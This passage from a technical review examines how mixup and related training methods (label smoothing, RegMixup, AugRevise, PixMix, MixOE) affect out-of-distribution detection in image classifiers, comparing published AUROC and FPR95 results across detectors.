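If most of the damage is in the logits, it should be possible to repair much of it without retraining the whole network. The last layer computes the logits from the features with one matrix of weights and one list of constants. AugDelete, the repair that Xiong and colleagues propose, replaces only these. It runs the training images through the network once, stores their features, and trains a new last layer on them with ordinary labels and without mixup. (Their other remedy, AugRevise, changes the training of the whole network.)

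The next table gives the results for ResNet-50 networks trained on the full 1,000-class ImageNet. Each cell shows AUROC and then FPR95, in percent. ASH removes the smaller feature values before computing the logits. NNGuide multiplies an input's energy by a number that is high if the input's features point in the same direction as those of nearby training images with high energy.

| Score | v1 | v2 | v2 with AugDelete |
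|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 83.02 / 53.02 | 72.84 / 84.75 | 83.08 / 63.11 |
| ASH | 83.97 / 49.62 | 53.53 / 90.59 | 81.70 / 65.11 |
| NNGuide | 86.68 / 44.81 | 65.77 / 72.07 | 77.54 / 58.22 |
| KNN | 80.64 / 52.50 | 79.91 / 55.09 | 79.91 / 55.09 |

Going from v1 to v2 lowered AUROC by about 10 points for MLS, 21 for NNGuide and 30 for ASH, which ended up little better than guessing. KNN lost less than one point, so it went from the weakest of the four scores on v1 to the strongest on v2. These drops come from the whole v2 recipe, so they overstate the effect of mixup alone. In the ImageNet-200 runs, mixup accounted for three of the roughly four points that v2 lost.

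AugDelete brought the AUROC for MLS back to the v1 level and kept nearly all of v2's extra accuracy (80.31%, against 80.92% before the repair and 76.18% for v1). Xiong and colleagues got a large improvement from only 10% of the training images, and the gains leveled off at 20% to 30%. The AUROC for KNN did not change because KNN never uses the last layer.

The FPR95 figures are less reassuring. The FPR95 of MLS fell from 84.75% to 63.11%, still ten points worse than v1. KNN had a lower FPR95, 55.09%, than the repaired MLS.

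The repair was also incomplete on ImageNet-200, where it raised the v2 network's AUROC from 82.78% to 85.57%, about two thirds of the way back to v1's. Xiong and colleagues attribute the remaining loss to the features, which AugDelete does not change. NNGuide's partial recovery fits that explanation. However, any damage to the features barely affects nearest-neighbor distances.

### A test from label smoothing

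*Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024), an independent analysis of label smoothing, supports part of this account. It studies a different task, in which all the classes are known and the system uses the MSP to reject the predictions most likely to be wrong.

Xia and colleagues subtract the ordinary gradient on the top logit from the label-smoothing gradient. What remains is the extra downward push from smoothing:

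β × (1 − P_error − 1/K)

Here P_error is the true probability that the prediction is wrong. With β = 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the push is about 0.095 for a prediction with a 95% chance of being right and about 0.040 for one with a 40% chance. Smoothing therefore holds back the logits most where the network is most likely to be right, and a wrong prediction that looks confident keeps more of its lead.

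Measurements by Xia and colleagues are consistent with this. They compared correct and incorrect predictions that had the same MSP. In an ordinary ResNet-50 the two groups had similar top logits, but in a ResNet-50 trained with label smoothing the incorrect predictions had higher ones.

They then pooled 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of predictions with the highest MSP. The networks had been trained only on photographs, so the sketches represent data that the networks fit less well.

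| Training | Photographs accepted | Of these, wrong | Sketches accepted | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7,940 | 94 | 1,148 | 74 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.1 | 7,422 | 174 | 1,666 | 296 |
| Label smoothing, β = 0.3 | 6,726 | 258 | 2,362 | 647 |

The strongest smoothing doubled the number of accepted sketches and raised the error rate among them from 6.4% to 27.4%. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, showed the same pattern less strongly.

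Xia and colleagues also tested a repair, logit normalization, which divides the logits by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the score. This lowers the score of predictions whose logits are all large, and after label smoothing these are more often wrong. The repair greatly improved the networks trained with label smoothing and made little difference to ordinary ones. The explanation predicts this, since in ordinary networks the size of the top logit adds little to the information already in the MSP.

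How far this carries over to mixup and new classes is uncertain. The sketches test covariate shift, not new classes. Xia and colleagues left out mixup and CutMix because both change the labels, and they name mixup as a subject for future work. Xiong and colleagues also caution that a method can be good at catching a network's mistakes but bad at catching new classes, or the reverse.

If OOD inputs behave like wrong predictions, mixup should hurt energy and MLS more than the MSP. Those two scores increase with the overall level of the logits, which does not affect the MSP. The CIFAR-10 results below, where energy loses about four times as much as the MSP, fit this prediction.

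### Evidence from 56 training recipes

Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 models using 21 detectors and eight OOD sets. The mean AUROC across these detectors and sets was 84.13% for the ResNet-50 trained with mixup, 79.65% for CutMix and 74.33% for torchvision's v2 recipe, which was among the lowest of the 56.

Some of their other recipes mix pixels but not labels, which helps show whether mixing labels causes the harm. AugMix blends several distorted copies of one image, and PixMix blends an image with unrelated patterns such as fractals. Both keep the image's original label. Mean FPR95 was 40.78% for AugMix and 44.60% for the shorter of two PixMix runs, close to the 42.05% for ordinary training and well below the figures for mixup and CutMix. Blending pixels alone did little harm, which agrees with the runs on ImageNet-200, but this evidence is weaker because the recipes differ in other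 ways, including training length.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the ID images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified. For most networks, detectors scored about ten AUROC points higher when separating OOD images from the correctly classified images than from the misclassified ones. For networks trained with mixup or CutMix, that difference almost disappeared. This would be expected if mixed labels lower the scores of correct predictions most, as the label-smoothing analysis suggests.

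Krumpl and colleagues plotted the top logits of four networks on ImageNet and on iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs used as OOD data. The logits covered a narrower range after mixup than after ordinary training, and those of ID and OOD images overlapped more. With CutMix and v2, the range narrowed and the overlap grew further. The table gives FPR95 in percent for the maximum logit and for ReAct, a detector that caps unusually large feature values before computing the logits.

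| Training | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.62 | 16.75 |
| Mixup | 57.70 | 40.46 |
| CutMix | 70.93 | 58.51 |
| Torchvision v2 | 77.52 | 88.55 |

ReAct nearly halved FPR95 on the ordinary network but raised it on the v2 network. It relies on a difference seen in ordinary networks, where ID images produce fairly even feature values and OOD images produce more variable ones. Mixup weakens this difference, and the v2 recipe weakens it further. ReAct's results on an ordinary network are therefore a poor guide to its performance with v2 weights.

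After mixup training, the feature vectors were also shorter and less spread out, and they varied along fewer independent directions. CutMix had slightly stronger effects. In the v2 network, the share of near-zero feature values was more than 100 times as high as in the ordinary network.

These changes may explain both the success of AugDelete and its limits. Shorter feature vectors give smaller logits if the last layer stays the same. A retrained last layer can compensate with larger weights, but it cannot recover differences between images that the features no longer represent. Sun and colleagues' KNN score scales every feature vector to length one, so shortening all the vectors equally would not affect it. No experiment has yet separated the effect of shorter vectors from the effect of losing differences between images.

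Krumpl and colleagues found that detectors based on distances or on correlations between features were the most stable across recipes. For networks with heavily modified training, they recommend KNN, a variant of the Mahalanobis score, and GRAM. GRAM checks whether features in many layers occur together as they did on the training data. Its AUROC averaged only 1.74 points lower across the recipes than on the ordinary network. A small trial with four vision transformers gave broadly similar results. Distance-based scores held up, but detectors that reshape feature values dropped a lot in performance.

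### How mixup changed nine scores on CIFAR-10

Few experiments report many scores for the same mixup-trained network. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* does so for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on six OOD sets. The paper also introduces its own score, HCM. The table gives the mean AUROC in percent.

| Score | Without mixup | With mixup | Change (points) |
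|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.05 | 84.44 | −3.61 |
| Energy | 88.74 | 73.40 | −15.34 |
| ODIN | 87.30 | 66.35 | −20.95 |
| KNN | 91.26 | 93.80 | +2.54 |
| Mahalanobis | 89.55 | 91.31 | +1.76 |
| ViM | 88.41 | 88.67 | +0.26 |
| NCI | 90.49 | 82.04 | −8.45 |
| fDBD | 76.30 | 20.49 | −55.81 |
| HCM | 85.04 | 90.30 | +5.26 |

The first three scores use the logits, and all of them got worse. On SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, energy fell from 85.38% to 55.39%, close to guessing. ODIN fell from 82.37% to 39.11%, partly reversing its ranking. KNN rose from 93.48% to 96.02% on the same images. A developer who tested only energy would conclude that mixup had ruined the network's ability to recognize unfamiliar images, when the information was still in its features.

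HCM needs a different kind of network. Instead of logits, the network outputs a length R and a direction vector d, and its prediction is R × d. Training pulls d toward length one, but nothing forces it to reach that length exactly. The score measures how far it misses:

u(x) = R × | ‖d‖ − 1 |

A larger u means more uncertainty. Suppose R = 1 and an image is equally likely to show a cat, (1, 0), or a dog, (0, 1). With a squared-error loss, the best output is their average, (0.5, 0.5). That vector has length 0.71, so u = 0.29. For a clear cat, d is close to (1, 0) and u is close to zero.

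Mixup helped HCM more than any other score. The paper's text reports a gain of 6.38 points, but the averages in its tables give 5.26. The paper attributes the gain to blended labels, which supply examples that lie between classes, whereas ordinary labels push every prediction toward a single class direction. A label of (0.7, 0.3) has length 0.76, so the network learns to make some predictions shorter than one.

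This explanation is incomplete. The label (0.7, 0.3) splits into a length, R = 0.76, and a direction of length exactly one. Training on it therefore pushes the network to reduce R, but does not directly push the length of d away from its target, and that deviation is what the score measures. Without mixup, HCM also had a lower AUROC than every other score except fDBD. Even with mixup, it remained below KNN, whether or not KNN's network used mixup.

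The results for NCI and fDBD complicate the division between logits and features, because both scores use the features and both lost AUROC. fDBD estimates how far an input's features are from the boundaries between classes. The last layer determines those boundaries, so changing that layer can change the score even if the features stay the same.

That alone is unlikely to account for a fall of 55.81 points. In the study by Krumpl and colleagues, fDBD was among the most stable detectors, averaging only 2.17 points below its result on the ordinary network. Its AUROC in the CIFAR-10 experiment was already poor without mixup (57.27% on images of textures), which may point to a problem with the implementation or settings. Until someone repeats the test, the evidence for using feature distances on mixup-trained networks is good for KNN and reasonable for Mahalanobis, but does not extend to every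 score that uses features.

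## Training changes meant to restore the gap

A developer who can retrain the classifier can try to prevent mixup's damage to the logits, rather than work around it with a score such as KNN. RegMixup adds unblended images back into training, and AugRevise also pushes the logits of blends below those of real photographs. Same-class mixup and PixMix leave the labels unchanged. RegMixup and AugRevise recover most or all of the detection performance that mixup loses, and they keep its gain in accuracy. It is less certain that any of these methods beats ordinary training, especially on new classes that resemble the known ones.

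### RegMixup

Mixup usually blends every image in a batch with another, and the weight λ is almost never exactly 0 or 1, so the network trains on almost no clean images with clean labels. Pinto and colleagues argue that it therefore learns to predict a softened label for every input, which leaves it uncertain about ID and OOD images alike.

The premise holds only in a strict sense. At α = 0.3, the value they used for mixup on CIFAR, about 28% of draws give one image more than 99% of the weight. About one in ten random pairs in CIFAR-10 also come from the same class, so their labels stay one-hot. The network therefore trains on many nearly clean examples, and the argument needs a measurement to support it.

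In one experiment, researchers took 1,000 pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, made 20 evenly spaced blends of each pair, and measured the entropy of each network's predictions. The ordinary network had low entropy at every mixing weight λ, even for half-and-half blends. The mixup network had higher entropy at almost every λ, including values where the blend was close to a real photograph.

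RegMixup adds a second term to the loss, so that each step trains on a clean image and a blend:

L = CE(f(x₁), y₁) + η × CE(f(x̃), ỹ)

Here CE is the cross-entropy loss, f(x) is the network's class probabilities, and η sets the weight of the blend. Pinto and colleagues used η = 1, which amounts to training on equal parts clean and blended data, and found that performance varied little with η.

The extra term also changes which α works best. Under plain mixup, strong blending hurts accuracy because the network trains on images unlike the photographs it must classify, so the most accurate α tends to be small, often around 0.2. With clean images in the loss, the most accurate settings found were α = 20 for CIFAR-10 and α = 10 for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At α = 20, about 95% of mixing weights fall between 0.35 and 0.65, so nearly every blend is heavy.

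On CIFAR-100, raising α from 0.3 to 10 lowered the WideResNet's validation accuracy from 81.06% to 79.24% under plain mixup, but raised it from 81.82% to 82.51% under RegMixup. On ImageNet, the accuracy of a network trained with plain mixup fell from 77.10% at α = 0.1 to 72.17% at α = 10.

One term trains the network on clean labels such as (1, 0, 0), which have zero entropy, while the other trains it on blended labels, whose entropy reaches log 2, or about 0.69, for a half-and-half blend (0.5, 0.5, 0). When Pinto and colleagues repeated their entropy test on a RegMixup network, entropy was very low near λ = 0 and λ = 1 and high everywhere between. This band of high entropy separates the known classes from one another. They expect OOD inputs to fall in it too, because heavy blends look like images of no known class.

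The next table gives RegMixup's AUROC in percent and the change from ordinary training in points.

| ID → OOD | WideResNet | Change | ResNet-50 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 89.63 | +1.02 | 89.63 | +1.02 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 96.72 | +0.72 | 95.39 | +2.19 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 90.19 | +3.75 | 90.04 | +2.22 |
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 81.27 | +0.21 | 79.44 | +0.11 |
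| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 89.32 | +9.64 | 88.66 | +6.21 |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 83.13 | +2.14 | 82.56 | +2.67 |

RegMixup beat ordinary training in all twelve comparisons, whereas plain mixup lost eleven of them. The gains were uneven, and in the near-OOD case, where one CIFAR set was the ID data and the other the OOD data, they were about one point at most. On ImageNet-O, RegMixup reached 57.05%, against 55.97% for ordinary training, and neither is much better than guessing.

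These RegMixup figures were computed with the same energy-like score that worsened plain mixup's results. That score depends on the overall level of the logits, so the fact that it works again suggests RegMixup repairs them.

Pinto and colleagues also compared RegMixup with an ensemble of five ordinary networks, which takes five times as much compute to train and run. They write in their summary that RegMixup wins in most cases, but the ensemble won eight of the twelve comparisons in the CIFAR detection tests.

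RegMixup's gains in accuracy under covariate shift are more consistent. The table gives percent accuracy for the WideResNet on the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 on the ImageNet sets.

| Test images | Ordinary | Mixup | RegMixup |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 76.60 | 81.68 | 83.13 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted | 52.54 | 56.99 | 59.44 |
| CIFAR-10.2 (newly collected photographs) | 84.79 | 86.55 | 88.05 |
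| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 36.41 | 39.05 | 39.76 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.72 | 26.34 | 26.98 |

Training takes almost 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with about 1.2 times for mixup. Running the finished network costs nothing extra.

RegMixup differs from mixup in two ways, in that it also trains on the clean images and uses a much larger α. Pinto and colleagues did not report detection results for RegMixup at a small α or for plain mixup at a large one, so their results cannot show how much each change contributed.

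Their preliminary tests with CutMix suggest that a lack of clean images is not the whole problem. They applied CutMix to every training image, then added clean images in the same way as for RegMixup. Adding the clean images lowered AUROC in eight of the twelve comparisons, including a drop from 85.39% to 80.52% for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 against SVHN.

### Later tests of RegMixup

Xiong and colleagues included RegMixup in their ImageNet-200 experiments, with the maximum logit as the score. All figures are percentages.

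| Training | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.00 | 46.90 | 86.37 |
| Mixup | 84.00 | 57.81 | 86.87 |
| RegMixup | 86.97 | 48.03 | 87.58 |
| Mixup as revised in AugRevise | 87.72 | 42.09 | 87.28 |

RegMixup recovered nearly all of the AUROC that mixup had lost and had the highest accuracy of the four, but it did not detect OOD inputs better than ordinary training.

The ImageNet comparison by Krumpl and colleagues is less favorable to RegMixup, whose mean FPR95 was 45.87%, against 52.89% for mixup and 42.05% for ordinary training. RegMixup thus recovered about two thirds of the performance lost with mixup. Both tests support RegMixup as a repair for mixup, but neither reproduces the consistent improvement over ordinary training that Pinto and colleagues found on CIFAR.

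### AugRevise

Xiong and colleagues propose AugRevise, a training method that addresses a weakness in RegMixup's loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the predicted probabilities, which do not change when the same amount is added to every logit. For a half-and-half blend of a cat and a dog, the logits (10, 10, 0) and (5, 5, −5) give identical probabilities, almost exactly 50% for each animal. But the maximum logit is 10 in the first case and 5 in the second, so a blend can fit its label almost perfectly and still have a maximum logit as high as a real photograph's.

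Heavy blends have top logits similar to those of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, so Xiong and colleagues reason that lowering the logits of these blends should also lower OOD logits. In their measurements, RegMixup did not reliably separate blends from real images.

AugRevise keeps both of RegMixup's loss terms and adds a separation loss, computed in four steps:

1. For a clean image and a blend made from it, add up the exponentials of the logits. Call the sums A (clean) and B (blend). Their logarithms are the two energy scores.
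2. Compute the blend's share of the total, P = B / (A + B).
3. Let m be the larger of λ and 1 − λ, and set a target share Q = m / (m + 1).
4. Penalize the difference between the share and its target with the loss −Q log P − (1 − Q) log(1 − P).

The loss is lowest when P = Q, which means B = mA, so a heavier blend should get a lower score. For a half-and-half blend, m is 0.5 and the target share is one third, so B should be half of A. For a blend at λ = 0.9, the target share is 0.47, and B should be 90% of A.

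Xiong and colleagues say the method makes the clean image's maximum logit 1/m times that of the blend, or twice as large for a half-and-half blend. Their formula requires a much smaller gap, because it sets the ratio of the summed exponentials, and taking logarithms turns that ratio into a difference. If a photograph has an energy of 10, the target for its half-and-half blend is 10 − log 2, or 9.31, rather than 5. The loss also rises if the blend's energy falls below this target. The case for AugRevise therefore depends on its results rather than on the stated ratio.

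The results so far are good. The revised mixup separated ID images from blends better than RegMixup did, and its blends were harder to tell from OOD images, as intended. In the ImageNet-200 table above, its AUROC was 0.75 points higher than RegMixup's and its FPR95 was about six points lower, with a small loss of accuracy.

The full AugRevise recipe also includes random erasing and TrivialAugment, which had done little harm in earlier tests. It drops label smoothing and finishes by retraining the last layer with AugDelete. On ImageNet-200 the recipe reached an AUROC of 87.88%, and putting label smoothing back lowered this to 87.17%. The next table compares the AUROC, in percent, of the full recipe and ordinary training on three datasets.

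| Score | CIFAR-100: ordinary | CIFAR-100: AugRevise | ImageNet-200: ordinary | ImageNet-200: AugRevise | ImageNet: ordinary | ImageNet: AugRevise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLS | 80.36 | 83.69 | 87.00 | 87.88 | 83.02 | 84.77 |
| KNN | 81.29 | 83.88 | 86.54 | 87.00 | 80.64 | 82.56 |
| NNGuide | 80.84 | 84.51 | 87.83 | 89.31 | 86.68 | 87.17 |

AugRevise improved all nine results, by between 0.5 and 3.7 points, and raised accuracy on every dataset. KNN improved too, so the training must have changed the features as well as the logits. Part of the gain may come from the extra image alterations, which the ordinary networks were trained without. That is most likely on CIFAR-100, where accuracy rose from 77.26% to 82.10%.

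### Same-class mixup

If blended labels cause the problem, a simple remedy is to blend only images of the same class. Mixing two cat images gives the label λ(1, 0, 0) + (1 − λ)(1, 0, 0) = (1, 0, 0) for any λ. The label stays one-hot, so training keeps pushing the correct logit higher.

Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Vicinal Risk Minimization for Lightweight Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this idea for a different reason. They expected blends within a class to tighten the network's decision boundaries around the training data, so that fewer OOD inputs would get confident predictions. They trained ResNet-34 networks and applied three existing OOD detection scores. The table gives AUROC in percent, with ordinary training before the slash and same-class mixup after it.

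| ID → OOD | MSP | Mahalanobis | ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 90.21 / 90.30 | 98.67 / 97.94 | 97.19 / 93.46 |
| CIFAR-10 → Tiny ImageNet | 88.73 / 89.82 | 97.97 / 99.07 | 92.68 / 93.91 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 89.51 / 90.24 | 98.69 / 99.40 | 92.27 / 94.47 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 75.79 / 74.24 | 98.13 / 96.82 | 89.34 / 74.64 |
| CIFAR-100 → Tiny ImageNet | 65.45 / 70.98 | 96.44 / 96.94 | 77.94 / 69.86 |
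| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 66.90 / 73.94 | 97.89 / 98.35 | 80.20 / 73.70 |

Same-class mixup raised AUROC in ten of twelve comparisons on Tiny ImageNet and LSUN, and both exceptions used ODIN on CIFAR-100. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, it lowered AUROC in five of six comparisons and raised it by only 0.09 points in the other. The largest gain was for the MSP on CIFAR-100 against LSUN, from 66.90% to 73.94%, and the largest loss was for ODIN on CIFAR-100 against SVHN, from 89.34% to 74.64%.

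The experiment has a serious confound. Ravikumar and colleagues compared the same-class networks with networks that had received standard training, but the same-class networks also had an extra output class, trained on images of Gaussian noise. The extra class could account for some of the gains, some of the losses, or both.

Only one of their tests included the noise class in both networks' training. It used a small network trained on handwritten digits, with uniform noise as the OOD data. Same-class mixup raised AUROC from 0.97 to 1.00 and lowered accuracy from 98.83% to 98.52%. The comparison is fair, but the test is easy because both networks had already trained on similar noise.

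The ordinary CIFAR-100 networks were also weak. Ravikumar and colleagues quote earlier MSP results from Lee and colleagues, with AUROCs of 79.5% on SVHN, 77.2% on Tiny ImageNet and 75.8% on LSUN. All three are higher than the results with same-class mixup. The seven-point gain on LSUN may therefore only have made up for a poor baseline.

ODIN's failure is harder to explain. When ODIN divides the logits by a large constant T, its score for K classes is approximately

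1/K + (z_max − z_mean) / (K × T)

where z_max is the largest logit and z_mean is the average of all of them. ODIN then measures how far the top logit stands above the average, so it is sensitive to the size of the logits in a way that the MSP is not. This fits the CIFAR-10 results for ordinary mixup in *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping*, where ODIN lost even more than energy did.

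Same-class mixup does not soften the labels, however, and ODIN still lost nearly all of its advantage over the MSP. ODIN beat the MSP by 12 to 14 points on each OOD set with the ordinary CIFAR-100 network, but the two were within about a point of each other with the same-class network. Either blending images can make ODIN less effective even when the labels are not blended, or the noise class was the cause.

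### PixMix, and whether images or labels do the harm

PixMix gives better evidence on this question because it blends images heavily and always keeps the original label. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, built a collection of 14,230 fractals and 4,700 feature visualizations, which are patterns generated to excite particular neurons in a network. Neither kind of picture belongs to any class. The method works as follows:

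1. Take a training image and, half the time, apply a standard alteration such as rotation.
2. Choose at random how many rounds of mixing to do, up to a maximum of four.
3. In each round, blend the current image with either a freshly altered copy of the original or a picture from the collection. The blend adds or multiplies pixel values, with weights that need not sum to one.
4. Train on the result with the original image's label.

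The table compares PixMix with other training methods by mean AUROC, in percent, over several OOD sets. The CIFAR results use a WideResNet, and the ImageNet results use a ResNet-50.

| Training | Label | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Kept | 91.9 | 77.7 | 79.7 |
| Cutout | Kept | 91.4 | 74.3 | 81.7 |
| AugMix | Kept | 89.2 | 84.9 | 84.2 |
| PixMix | Kept | 97.0 | 89.3 | 85.7 |
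| Mixup | Mixed | 88.2 | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| CutMix | Mixed | 92.0 | 74.4 | 78.4 |

Mixup had the lowest AUROC on all three datasets and PixMix the highest. Blending pixels therefore does not have to hurt detection.

In a variant of PixMix closer to mixup, Hendrycks and colleagues replaced the fractals and visualizations with 300,000 ordinary photographs from the internet. The CIFAR-100 network trained on images blended with unrelated photographs, much as in mixup, but each image kept its original label. Its AUROC was 86.2%, 8.5 points above ordinary training, while mixup's was 6 points below ordinary training. A network trained on images blended only with altered copies of themselves reached 86.5%.

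These results suggest that the labels are the main source of harm. Label smoothing is further evidence, because it worsens detection without changing the images. But the comparison between PixMix and mixup is not exact, because PixMix also rotates and recolors images and takes its photographs from outside the training set. A cleaner test would train on mixup's own blends and give each one only the label of the image with more weight. None of these papers reports such a test.

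Some results also count against the simple rule that mixed labels do harm and unmixed labels do not. AugMix keeps the original label, yet it lowered AUROC on CIFAR-10 by 2.7 points. On CIFAR-100, Cutout lowered AUROC as much as CutMix did, so covering part of the image could explain all of CutMix's loss there. Adding CutMix to PixMix left AUROC almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.3%, even though CutMix mixes labels. The effect of mixed labels evidently depends on the rest of the training recipe.

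PixMix's gains depend heavily on the choice of OOD data. Three of the seven OOD sets contain artificial images: two kinds of random noise and a set of computer-generated blobs. In a further experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned one network with PixMix and another with outlier exposure, and reported results for each OOD set separately. The ID data is Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. All figures are AUROC in percent.

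| OOD set | Ordinary | PixMix | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| Rademacher noise (each pixel value is −1 or 1) | 47.7 | 100.0 | 90.2 |
| Blobs | 41.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Textures | 66.6 | 80.3 | 91.4 |
| SVHN | 96.6 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| ImageNet | 63.0 | 71.5 | 86.5 |
| Places69 (scene types not in Places365) | 61.5 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| Average | 64.2 | 87.6 | 89.2 |

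PixMix raised the average by 23.4 points, but more than four fifths of that gain came from the three artificial sets. It gained less than one point on new types of scene, which are the closest of these sets to near-OOD data. This may help explain why PixMix did no better than ordinary training in the comparison by Krumpl and colleagues, which used a different mix of OOD sets and many more detectors. Outlier exposure beat PixMix by less than one point on new scenes, but by 11 points on textures and 15 on ImageNet photographs.

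## Mixing training images with collected outliers

Outlier exposure requires images from outside the known classes (outliers), and in the Places365 test it barely improved the detection of new types of scene. To make better use of the outliers, MixOE blends each one with a training image, and diverseMix blends them with one another. Both improved on plain outlier exposure in their own tests, but how much they help, and sometimes whether they help or hurt, depends on how closely the outliers resemble the inputs the model receives in use.

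### Outlier exposure and the region it leaves open

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add a second term to the classifier's loss:

L = CE(f(x), y) + η × CE(f(x′), u)

The first term is ordinary training on an ID image x with label y. In the second term, x′ is an outlier, and the target u = (1/K, …, 1/K) assigns equal probability to each of the K classes. If a three-class network gives an outlier probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%, the push on each logit is the target minus the probability, which gives −0.47, +0.18 and +0.28. The push is zero when the three logits are equal.

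Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained image classifiers this way for ten epochs, with η = 0.5. For CIFAR, the outliers came from a web collection of 80 million tiny images, with the CIFAR images removed. The average AUROC of the MSP on OOD sets not used in training rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100.

The loss controls the network's output only at the training images and the outliers. Suppose a classifier is trained on 200 species of bird, and the outliers are photographs of furniture, food and buildings. The network can satisfy both terms of the loss by being confident about anything that looks like a bird and uncertain about everything else. It would then give a confident answer for a photograph of a 201st species.

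*Mixture Outlier Exposure* looked for this gap in the features of a classifier trained only on ID images. It projected the features onto a plane and plotted the known classes, the outliers, and test images of either unrelated subjects or unseen species or models. The outliers surrounded the images of unrelated subjects. The images of unseen species or models spread over a much wider area, and many lay close to or inside the known classes, where there were few outliers. A two-dimensional plot of 2,048 features can be misleading, particularly since the projection was trained only to separate the known classes, but the detection results below agree with this one.

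### MixOE: fading from a class to uncertainty

MixOE, the method that the same paper proposes, fills the gap with blends. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an ID image x with its label y, an outlier x′, and a weight λ from Beta(α, α).
2. Blend the images, x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x′, or paste a rectangle of one into the other as in CutMix.
3. Blend the targets in the same proportion, ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)u.
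4. Minimize CE(f(x), y) + η × CE(f(x̃), ỹ).

With three classes and λ = 0.7, a blend of a cat image and an outlier has the target (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). With K classes, the target probability for the cat class is λ + (1 − λ)/K, which falls linearly from 1 for a pure cat image to 1/K for a pure outlier. Fixing λ at 0 gives plain outlier exposure.

MixOE softens a training image's label only in proportion to how much of an outlier it mixes into the image, whereas label smoothing softens the labels of clean photographs. The MixOE loss also has a separate term for clean images with one-hot labels, as the RegMixup loss does. Both features should protect the logits of ordinary ID images.

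The benchmark uses four datasets, of aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds. For each dataset, a ResNet-50 was trained on 90 to 200 classes and the remaining classes were held out as fine-grained novelties, with three random choices of classes. Images from the other three datasets served as coarse novelties. The outliers came from WebVision, a collection of photographs found by web search, after 491,000 pictures related to any of the four subjects were removed. The networks started from ImageNet weights, which were learned partly from pictures of birds and cars, but this was true for every method.

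The table gives the percentage of novel images flagged when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images (100% minus FPR95), averaged over the three splits. Each cell gives the result for coarse novelties, then for fine-grained ones. All methods use the MSP as the score.

| Training | Aircraft | Cars | Butterflies | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.2 / 21.4 | 87.4 / 56.1 | 88.5 / 32.8 | 68.7 / 22.4 |
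| Outlier exposure | 98.8 / 20.1 | 99.9 / 52.5 | 93.4 / 31.0 | 98.0 / 21.4 |
| MixOE, blended | 91.2 / 27.5 | 99.6 / 63.0 | 94.9 / 38.5 | 86.3 / 26.7 |
| MixOE, pasted | 99.3 / 29.5 | 99.9 / 68.9 | 93.9 / 40.2 | 91.9 / 26.7 |
| ID images mixed, blended | 79.3 / 25.0 | 85.4 / 59.1 | 88.0 / 34.7 | 71.0 / 24.9 |
| ID images mixed, pasted | 67.1 / 24.9 | 75.3 / 65.2 | 85.6 / 35.2 | 64.3 / 24.7 |

In all four datasets, outlier exposure caught nearly all the coarse novelties but did slightly worse than ordinary training on fine-grained ones. MixOE did better than ordinary training on both, with gains of 4 to 13 points on fine-grained novelties, where pasting did at least as well as blending. On coarse novelties, MixOE roughly matched outlier exposure for cars and butterflies. For aircraft, the pasted version also roughly matched it, but the blended version fell about 8 points short. For birds,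 the two versions fell short by 6 and 12 points.

Detection rates were low before these gains, and on birds the better versions of MixOE still accepted about 73% of images of unseen species. The averages also include one split, the third for aircraft, where the blended version did worse than ordinary training, flagging 16.5% of unseen aircraft models compared with 18.5%.

MixOE raised classification accuracy by about one point on average, while outlier exposure lowered it by 0.3 points. The paper suggests that blends containing mostly in-distribution content act as extra training images, which helps when each class has only tens of photographs.

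### How much of the gain needs outliers

The last two rows of the table come from an ablation that replaces the outlier in each blend with a second ID image and uses the usual two-class label. The loss keeps its clean-image term, so it is RegMixup's loss rather than plain mixup's. That may be why the ablation does not show the damage that plain mixup does elsewhere.

Mixing only ID images improved the detection of fine-grained novelties in every dataset. The average gain across the four datasets was 2.7 points with blending and 4.3 with pasting, compared with 5.8 and 8.1 for MixOE. Mixing without any outliers therefore gives about half of MixOE's benefit on fine-grained novelties. The ablation's gains in AUROC were smaller, and on aircraft they were close to zero.

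On coarse novelties, blending ID images with each other improved detection on aircraft and slightly on birds, while pasting made it worse on all four datasets. One possible explanation is that a blend of two ID images always has a label of at least 50% for one class, so the network is never trained to be less confident than that. In MixOE, the target confidence for a 200-class network can be as low as 0.5%.

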